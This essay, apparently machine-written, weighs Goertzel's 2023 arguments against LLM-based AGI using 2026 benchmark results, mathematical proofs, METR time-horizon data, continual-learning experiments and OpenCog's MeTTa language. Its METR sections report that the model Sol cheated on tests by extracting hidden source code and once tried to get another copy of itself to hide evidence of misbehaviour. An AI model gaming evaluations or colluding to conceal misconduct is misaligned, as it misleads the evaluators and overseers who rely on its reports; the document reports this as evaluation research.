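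ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter is arguably a fairer test of Goertzel's claim, because the claim covers LLMs with added memory, and human players also keep their thoughts between moves. The adapter is also a general-purpose tool with no strategy for these games. ARC Prize had earlier tested harnesses that researchers designed after seeing some of the public games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the credit for the high score belongs to the people who wrote that harness's strategy.

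In its notes for a game called s5i5, Astra invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the positions of the controls that changed them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Astra could keep, consult and revise these symbols as it played, which Yang and colleagues had not tested in their work on Llama. Astra's use of notes supports Goertzel's view that explicit representations of knowledge are useful, but weakens his argument that developers have to build a special store for them, because Astra wrote them as ordinary text. Notes for one game are still much less than the lasting store he has in mind.

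### Practice on similar puzzles

Training on similar tasks could explain some of these scores. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

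A developer could go much further by having a model invent millions of tasks, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the successful reasoning. The private tasks would then closely resemble ones the model had practised, even if none was identical. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. High scores on those versions are therefore weak evidence against the closed-scope description.

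This would be harder with ARC-AGI-3. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and mostly work differently. But OpenAI had about five months to create practice games between the release of the benchmark and the release of Astra, and ARC Prize's analysis does not establish whether it did. Sol's score improved without further training, but that does not explain how Sol acquired the underlying ability.

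Even if OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of invented games, Astra would still have had to discover the rules of the private ones. It would therefore have learned how to learn a game, much as Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned how to combine new words. That skill is broader than playing any number of known games, but it might not extend to tasks that are nothing like games.

Astra also needed little experience with each game. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Goertzel's complaint that neural networks need too much data therefore does not apply here after training. But the computation for the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas ARC Prize paid its human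 testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Unlike most problems outside a computer, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

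### Unsolved mathematics

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The problem writers knew the answers, so the result shows great mathematical skill but not the ability to go beyond what anyone knows, which open problems test better.

Two of the results of 2026 were counterexamples. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* recounts that an OpenAI system found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about the maximum number of pairs among a given number of points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart, a problem he studied in 1946. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map made of polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old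 Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician had suggested the problem to him and that several independent mathematicians have verified the result. A counterexample can be very hard to find, but it requires less new theory than a proof that something holds in every case.

#### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite values. OpenAI says that an unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra then translated it into a form a computer could check.

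Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had made progress on Navier–Stokes with the help of LLMs but had not yet published it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called OpenAI's announcement a milestone, but noted that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The strategy adds an outside force to the fluid to produce the infinite values. Choosing a promising route is a large part of solving such a problem, so it would be wrong to credit the whole advance to the model. On 20 November, the day Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own, Live Science still described OpenAI's result as awaiting scrutiny.

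OpenAI released another 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he did not understand the mathematics. His check gives some assurance that the steps follow from one another, but it cannot show that the formal statements match the problems they are meant to solve or that the results matter. Mathematicians were still working through the results in November.

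#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a set of well-understood ones. If the hypothesis is true, mathematicians' estimates of how many primes are below a given number are about as accurate as they could be.

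Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a readable paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the axioms of logic and mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The next day, both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which is responsible for Lean's library of formal mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

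Besides checking the individual steps, the verifiers confirmed that the formal statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that the Clay Institute still lists the problem as open. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even so, the evidence for this proof is much stronger than the evidence for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

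Claude's share of the work is harder to determine. Alpöge says that he steered the search for about six weeks while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument uses a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of how long to make the chain, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He also admits that he has limited mastery of some of the mathematics, so he can't have supplied all of it himself. But he works for the company that makes Claude, and we can't tell from his account how far the model would have got without an expert to guide it.

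Earlier in the year, an internal version of Claude raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic said at the time it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The eventual proof may well have used different ones.

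De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann result is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Researchers have since cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines. The objection is reasonable as a view of what mathematics is for. It does not affect whether an LLM helped to establish something nobody knew, though people cannot judge how original the argument's ideas are until they understand it.

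### Other proposed tests of AGI

In its report of 10 September, which responded to the claims by Huang and Brockman, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the many tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Astra's scores were near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. It scored lower on OSWorld 2.0 (72.6%), which tests whether a system can operate a computer; Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), a set of tasks done by typing commands; and Humanity's Last Exam (57.2%), a collection of expert-level questions.

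The AGI Society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Its list also includes the Coffee Test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Astra has no body, so it would need a robot to attempt this. The lack of results doesn't show whether Astra would pass, but it does mean that Huang and Brockman made their claims before anyone had run much of the relevant testing.

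The society also pointed out that an internal model more capable than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do. This matters more for the claim that Astra is AGI than for Goertzel's claim, which is about LLMs as a class.

Gary Marcus answered Huang by citing ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. The two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a system's intelligence was general. The tasks include learning the basics of a new video game within hours, turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and in Lean are relevant to the first two, but they are not evidence that a system could do eight of the ten, since several of the others depend on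 literary judgement or reliable factual accuracy.

### How far the results go beyond a closed scope

The Riemann proof counts against Goertzel's description of an LLM as a repository of special cases that can only recycle what it has seen, because its training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He could reply that the proof falls within a closed scope because training data contain many other proofs, but if the term covers a result like this, it excludes very little in mathematics. The result also weakens his argument that an LLM trained on the writing of 1923 would not have arrived at the science of 2023, because a model trained on existing mathematics has now gone beyond it, though with an expert's help.

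Goertzel has a better defence based on the proof's contents. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said after an early analysis that it contained practically all the number theory of the last fifty years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, as saying before the proof appeared that people value problems like this because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Claude found a new connection, it combined known parts in an extraordinarily difficult way, but Goertzel could still maintain that LLMs cannot open a new field. That would be much harder to maintain if mathematicians found a new type of mathematics in the proof, but they do not understand it well enough to tell.

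Mathematical work is also unusually easy for a computer to check. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers, and Lean provides that feedback. In physics, only observations can show whether a theory describes nature, even if every calculation is right. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra. VentureBeat described it as unverified and contested.

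Commentators have different views on how well AI will do at other kinds of work. Understanding AI suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). These views are compatible, because nobody has a reliable test for a good wedding plan. If both are right, the scope of LLMs is limited by what developers can check rather than, as Goertzel thought in 2023, by which tasks have examples on the Internet.

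## Memory, planning and learning after training

Goertzel expected LLMs to do badly at more than mathematics. In 2023, he listed weaknesses of GPT-4 and its contemporaries and said that they did not "appear to be remediable without radical architectural changes or additions". We can test his argument by checking which of those weaknesses remain. As far as outsiders know, the leading LLMs are still transformers, and Goertzel himself classed tools and external memory as modest additions. If a weakness has since gone away, his diagnosis of it was probably wrong.

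The table summarizes his claims. Much of the evidence on long tasks comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of estimates by a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

| Goertzel's claim in 2023 | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning: "no variation on transformers" will reach the level of PhD research | Computer-checked proofs of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis | Overtaken |
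| Programs: LLMs can write software only for situations "quite close to" their training examples | Lean code for new proofs; working models of unfamiliar games | Overtaken |
| Goals over time: LLMs cannot systematically pursue complex goals in a complex environment | Success on about half of tidy software tasks that take people many hours, but much less reliability in real work | Partly standing |
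| Knowing its own errors: self-understanding is "extremely limited", even within one conversation | Models check and revise their work, but do not normally see their own internal states | Partly standing |
| Memory of events: LLMs have no "lifelong episodic memory" like a person's | Saved notes and conversations, with parameters that stay fixed | Standing |
| Creativity: output is banal and lacks fundamental inventiveness | New mathematics of unknown originality; mostly unoriginal ideas in a research contest | Partly standing |
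| Managing goals of its own: "not possible to evaluate" | Tests that supply a goal or contain a fixed one | Untested |

### Errors that compound

Goertzel argued that nonsense "compounds multiplicatively" in reasoning. If one step in a long argument is wrong, everything that depends on it is probably worthless. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step argument without error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). He thought developers could reduce the nonsense enough to please users but still leave far too much for serious work in science or economics.

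In one of Goertzel's examples, GPT-4 multiplied 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944 and got the first three digits right, but its answer was about a thousand times too small. It then factored that answer incorrectly, with no indication of uncertainty. Goertzel accepted that a calculator would fix this, but said that GPT-4 did not build a model of the problem and reason within it, as a human student would.

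If the system can find and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes the 100-step argument about 90% of the time. This seems to be roughly what happened. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can handle mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. Goertzel knew of early methods for checking an LLM's reasoning, but he underestimated how much they would improve.

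He wrote that it felt "very intuitively clear" that transformers would not reach the level of PhD research. At the time, the best LLMs with plug-ins scored no more than 36% on SciBench, a set of university science problems. *hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, and that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in about two months, with formal proof checkers confirming the results. Together with the Riemann proof, these results are enough to overturn his claim for mathematics, though not for subjects where checking is harder.

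His description of AI-written programs as "quite close" to training examples also no longer seems fair. The Riemann proof, written in Lean, is itself a program, and the training data held no close example of it. Astra also wrote working simulations of games whose rules it had to discover. Outsiders cannot, however, measure how far the proof or the simulations are from the nearest training example.

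### What Goertzel predicted for 2026

In 2023, Goertzel wrote that advanced mathematics calls for modes of computation of which LLMs are "incapable without extensions or highly unnatural approaches". He had raised his expectations by the start of 2026. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) made an excellent prediction of "AI contributions to longstanding unsolved problems", possibly including progress on the Clay Institute's prize problems.

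The two statements do not strictly conflict, because he predicted contributions from AI, not from LLMs in particular, and a proof checker such as Lean is arguably an extension. But his definition of an LLM system allows for outside tools, so the breakthroughs he expected came from the kind of system he had considered unsuited to producing them.

In the same article, he wrote that continued scaling of current LLMs "likely won't" produce AGI. He thought a breakthrough to human-level AGI in 2026 was possible but not probable, and his best guess was 2027 or 2028, slightly earlier than his usual estimate of around 2029.

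### How long a task a model can finish

To measure progress on long tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would need, not by how long the model works. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

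*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 update, reports that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth once RL uses a large share of computing budgets, presumably because developers can multiply a small budget much faster than a large one.

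The recent estimates are very uncertain, because METR has few tasks long enough that the best models fail them. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and it warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. Estimates below that seem more dependable. When METR (2026) redid its estimates for 14 models with a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

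Models that cheat on tests make the problem worse. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of Sol's cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
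| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of these estimates as robust.

#### The cost of reliability

A 50% chance of success is also too low for many purposes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.58. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. METR cautions that it would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability accurately, so the two-minute figure only illustrates how shallow the curve is.

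Some of the unreliability is more predictable than it sounds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learned which tasks belonged to which group could use the agent with more confidence than its average success rate suggests.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a clear standard of success that a computer can apply. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when they were scored on the whole result and not just on whether it passed automatic tests.

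*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

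Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave an OpenAI gap of about threefold. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

METR's inspection of Anthropic is consistent with this account. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) describes a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The research still advanced mainly through people working with AI, rather than AI working fully autonomously. Anthropic removed most of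 the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Goertzel's claim that LLMs cannot systematically pursue complex goals is therefore too strong for long, well-defined projects. It holds up better when the goal is vague, the situation keeps changing, or several stages must all succeed.

He also distinguished pursuing a goal from forming one. He said that people's goals develop from their lives and change as their lives do, and that their reasons for adopting a goal affect how they pursue it. METR's tests cannot measure this because they supply the goal. In ARC-AGI-3, the system has to work out the goal, but the designers have already set it. Sol's cheating doesn't show that it can form goals, because finding a forbidden way to score points is different from deciding what is worth doing.

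### Noticing mistakes and having new ideas

After GPT-4 repeatedly failed at factoring, Goertzel remarked that it never concluded from the conversation that it could not factor numbers of that size. He said LLMs lacked "reflective sensing", meaning that they were not set up to reason about their own history or internal states.

Today's models do reason about their history, as Astra did when it tested its model of a game. According to METR, in some of the incidents OpenAI reported from its own use of Sol, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Sol would have needed some representation of what it had done wrong to try to hide it.

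The part of the claim about internal states is still mostly right. An LLM in ordinary use receives text, images and the results of its tools, but not readings of its own parameters or activity. Its accounts of its reasoning can also be inaccurate, as in the letter experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

Goertzel's main evidence about creativity was GPT-4's poetry. When he asked it for beat poems, it wrote neat stanzas full of smoky rooms and saxophones, even after he told it not to use stanzas. He thought the training objective was the cause, since predicting the most probable continuation is an awkward way to produce something interesting. In his January article he still found AI art often "derivative" and expected real novelty to come from methods beyond standard LLMs. Taste in poetry is hard to test, and his explanation is weaker now that training rewards more than probable continuations.

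Testing models on research ideas gives somewhat firmer evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models try to improve on an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The project's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas usable in principle but found many not very original, although he praised one from GPT-5.5.

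Those gains are small, but METR estimates that human contributors spent about 16 hours for every 1% of speedup, much of it on ideas that failed. The experiment suggests that the models were competent researchers with few surprising ideas, at least on this problem. The Riemann proof may contain better ideas, but its originality is still unknown.

### Why new learning erases old

Goertzel has a stronger case about learning after training. He proposes a "robot college student test" of whether a machine could go through university as a student does. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* says LLMs fail it because their knowledge is fixed once training ends. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, Goertzel calls transformers' inability to update their parameters from new experience a major limitation.

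The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it. A very small network shows why this is difficult. Suppose it has two weights, a and b, takes two numbers, x and y, and outputs ax + by. Training has set both weights to 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. The network now has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3.

The second input is zero in the new example, so b has no effect on the error. Backpropagation raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2 to 4. The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would have given both correct answers. The network had enough capacity to fit both examples, but the old one was no longer in the training data, so the penalty did not push the weights towards that solution.

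The same thing happens in an LLM on a much larger scale, because each skill depends on many parameters and each parameter contributes to many skills. Goertzel thinks this catastrophic forgetting calls for a better learning algorithm.

One partial remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the small network, alternating between the two examples would eventually lead to a = 3 and b = −1. But an LLM learns from trillions of tokens, too many to repeat every time it is taught something new. Repeating a small sample takes less computation, but the sample might leave out a skill that the new training then damages. Another remedy is to restrict how much training can change the weights that matter most for old tasks. This protects existing knowledge but makes it harder for the network to learn new tasks.

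### Keeping memories outside the network

Commercial products mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing new information as text. The simplest method is to keep the whole record of a conversation or project in the model's input. This works well until the record becomes too long. The number of comparisons in standard self-attention grows with the square of the input's length, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

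For larger records, the harness uses retrieval. It divides stored documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user asks a question, the harness converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the input. Like the notes a model writes for itself, retrieval erases nothing the model has already learned, and a user can inspect, correct or delete the stored text.

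Sol's improved score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model can learn this way within a task, but Sol retained what it learned about a game only while the harness kept the record.

Goertzel exaggerated in January when he complained that ChatGPT had no memory of last week's conversation, since OpenAI had already given it some access to users' earlier chats. He predicted that assistants in 2026 would have long-term memory that gradually built an understanding of a person's goals. In 2023 he had set a higher standard than recall. He said human memory organises events by place, time and their relationship to oneself and important others, and that attaching a memory store to an LLM "in a crude way" would not let it use the past as people do.

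A harness can easily attach dates and names to its notes. It is harder to find an event from eight months ago that bears on today's decision when the two share no words or obvious subject. Similarity search can miss such a connection, and the model cannot reason about a passage that the harness never retrieves. Saved chats are useful, but they are not the lifelong memory he described.

### Writing new knowledge into the weights

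Several recent experiments change a model's weights after training. Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a method called Synapse for teaching a model about new events without retraining it from scratch. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, uses invented events so that the answers could not be in the model's training data. Its 41 scenarios cover the years 2030 to 2035 and include elections, natural disasters and sports results, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup.

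Synapse uses a second language model to turn the events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. The first model trains on this material, learning to recall events, work out their consequences, and decline to answer when it has too little information. Inc. Russia reports that Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. For Gemma 3, the scores were 79.07% and 53.73%. The advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events.

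The updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking them up in an external database worked better. This suggests using the weights to hold connections between facts and a database to hold precise details. But the researchers have not tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news, so they have not shown that it can make one update after another without gradually losing the earlier ones, which is the hardest part of continual learning.

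In two experiments from November 2026, an LLM edited a model's weights directly instead of training it in the ordinary way. MIT researchers gave Astra, an LLM, access to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that kept getting stuck on reasoning problems. Astra changed 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that this raised the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

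The improvement is remarkable, but according to the commentary in Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026), Astra corrected a systematic fault that had prevented the small model from using what it had already learned, and did not teach it any new mathematics.

In the other experiment, Fan, Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois and five other universities had a model with 27 billion parameters edit itself. The model received its weights, graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. It could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions under the main procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by four points, and the third made no significant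 difference.

The model withdrew most of its edits after testing them, which is a modest sign that a model can evaluate changes to itself. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edits or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication, and the tests covered only mathematics and one family of models. As with the MIT result, higher accuracy on familiar kinds of problems is not evidence that the model acquired new knowledge.

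### Whether notes are enough

These experiments leave open whether learning has to change the model. Schuurmans's result shows that a frozen LLM with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so fixed parameters are not an absolute barrier. People also keep much of what they know in notebooks and files. LLMs start with so much general knowledge that a short note can convey a lot. For example, a programmer who writes "this project uses the old date format" does not need to explain what a date format is.

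A fixed model is also easier to control. Developers test a model before they release it, and those tests would be less informative if the model later rewrote itself. The Illinois researchers themselves want a person to approve every model their method produces.

However, some knowledge is very hard to write down. A radiologist who has studied 50,000 scans could not put everything she has learned into a manual, and a beginner with the manual would not read scans as well as she does. Notes also don't change the model itself, so if it misunderstands a subject, it may misread its notes on that subject every time. It also has to reread them in each session, whereas a person who has mastered a skill no longer needs the instructions.

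Developers can get around some of this by training each new model on what they learned from the last one. This produces lasting learning, but it takes months and human direction. That may be enough for a tool that many people use for similar work, but not for Goertzel's college student, who has to understand the first term's lessons before the second term begins.

A direct test would give two copies of the same model an unfamiliar job for several months. One would have only notes and retrieval, while the other would also update its weights. Researchers could then compare them on new problems from that job, and on their old skills to check for forgetting.

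Either outcome would support only part of Goertzel's case. If notes were enough, an LLM-led product could keep learning without a new learning algorithm, which would weaken his case against scaling in the wide sense. But the notes would be an explicit store of knowledge that the system could rewrite, much as his third claim requires, although in plain text instead of a metagraph. If the weights had to change, he would be right that the standard recipe lacks an important algorithm, but that algorithm might work entirely within a neural network.

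## How OpenCog stores knowledge

OpenCog stores knowledge in the Atomspace, in a form that ordinary programs can search, combine and change without a language model. Text notes, by contrast, are useful only to a system that can read them.

### What an Atom is

In a simple graph, each link joins two nodes. A link labelled "parent" from Ann to Bob can record that Ann is Bob's parent, but there is no direct way to record where this information came from, because a link cannot point to another link. A hypergraph lets one link join any number of nodes. OpenCog uses a metagraph, which also lets links join other links, so a link can connect the claim about Ann and Bob to its source. OpenCog calls both nodes and links Atoms.

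MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, represents a link as a list in brackets. Words that begin with a dollar sign are variables, which can stand for anything.

| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | `(parent Ann Bob)` |
| Rule | `(Implies (parent $x $y) (ancestor $x $y))` |
| Program | `(= (double $n) (* 2 $n))` |
| Statement about a rule | `(source (Implies (parent $x $y) (ancestor $x $y)) dictionary)` |

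The last entry contains the whole rule as one of its parts. Since all four entries have the same format, a program that can search for facts can also search for rules, other programs and comments on them. The projects call this meta-representation. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) extends the idea to the system's own activity. The steps of a running program would go into a "history" part of the metagraph, where another program could examine them.

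Nesting also lets OpenCog record a claim without treating it as true. If the store contains `(believes Dan (parent Ann Cara))`, a search for Ann's children will not return Cara, because the claim appears only as part of a statement about Dan.

Atoms can also have types and numerical values. A type specifies the kind of thing an Atom represents, as in `(: Ann Person)`. A truth value usually combines the estimated probability of a statement with a measure of the evidence for it, since an estimate of 90% is less reliable when based on ten cases than on ten thousand. PLN, OpenCog's method of uncertain reasoning, uses these truth values. ECAN, its method of directing attention, sets importance values, which influence how much memory and processing each Atom receives.

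An ordinary graph can encode anything a metagraph can, if extra nodes represent the links. Alexey Potapov accepts this in the Hyperon paper by Goertzel and colleagues, but objects that standard graph databases would then have to treat the extra nodes specially in every search. His case for the metagraph is about speed and convenience, so it does not show that a general intelligence needs one.

### How MeTTa runs a program

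A MeTTa program is a list of Atoms. According to TrueAGI's *MeTTa language specification*, the interpreter goes through them in order and adds each one to the Atomspace, unless an exclamation mark precedes it. In that case the interpreter evaluates the Atom and returns the result without storing it.

The basic operation is pattern matching. The pattern `(parent Ann $child)` matches the stored fact `(parent Ann Bob)` if `$child` stands for Bob. A variable that appears twice must have the same value both times, so `(parent $x $x)` would find only people listed as their own parents. Stored expressions can contain variables too, and the matcher then looks for values that make the pattern and the stored expression identical.

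Programs run by rewriting expressions. The Atom `(= (double $n) (* 2 $n))` lets the interpreter replace the left side with the right, but not the reverse. To evaluate `(double 4)`, the interpreter searches the Atomspace for a match to `(= (double 4) $result)`. It finds the rule, sets `$n` to 4 and gets `(* 2 4)`, which it evaluates to 8. If several rules match, it returns all their results, and if none does, it returns the expression unchanged. Running a program therefore consists mostly of searching the Atomspace.

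This method can also run a function backwards. In one of Potapov's examples, the store contains two facts, that Fritz croaks and that he eats flies, and two rules, that anything that does both is a frog and that frogs are green. Given a query for something green, MeTTa can use these rules to return Fritz. A function in most programming languages could only check whether a particular animal was green.

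Types restrict what a program can do. The declaration `(: age-of (-> Person Number))` makes the function `age-of` accept a person and return a number, so `(age-of 7)` produces an error. Types are optional, and because they are Atoms, a program can add new ones while it runs.

Some Atoms, called grounded atoms, stand for data or code outside MeTTa. These include numbers, the multiplication function and anything written in Python or Rust, including a whole neural network.

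### A rule the system can change

The following program stores two facts and then derives a third:

```
(parent Ann Bob)
(parent Bob Cara)
!(match &self
   (, (parent $x $y) (parent $y $z))
   (grandparent $x $z))
```

Here `&self` is the Atomspace that contains the program, and the comma means that both patterns must match with the same variable values. The last line gives the form of the answer. The first pattern matches both facts. If `$x` is Ann and `$y` is Bob, the second pattern becomes `(parent Bob $z)`, which matches when `$z` is Cara. If `$x` is Bob and `$y` is Cara, the search fails because the store lists no children for Cara. The only answer is `(grandparent Ann Cara)`, a fact that was not in the store.

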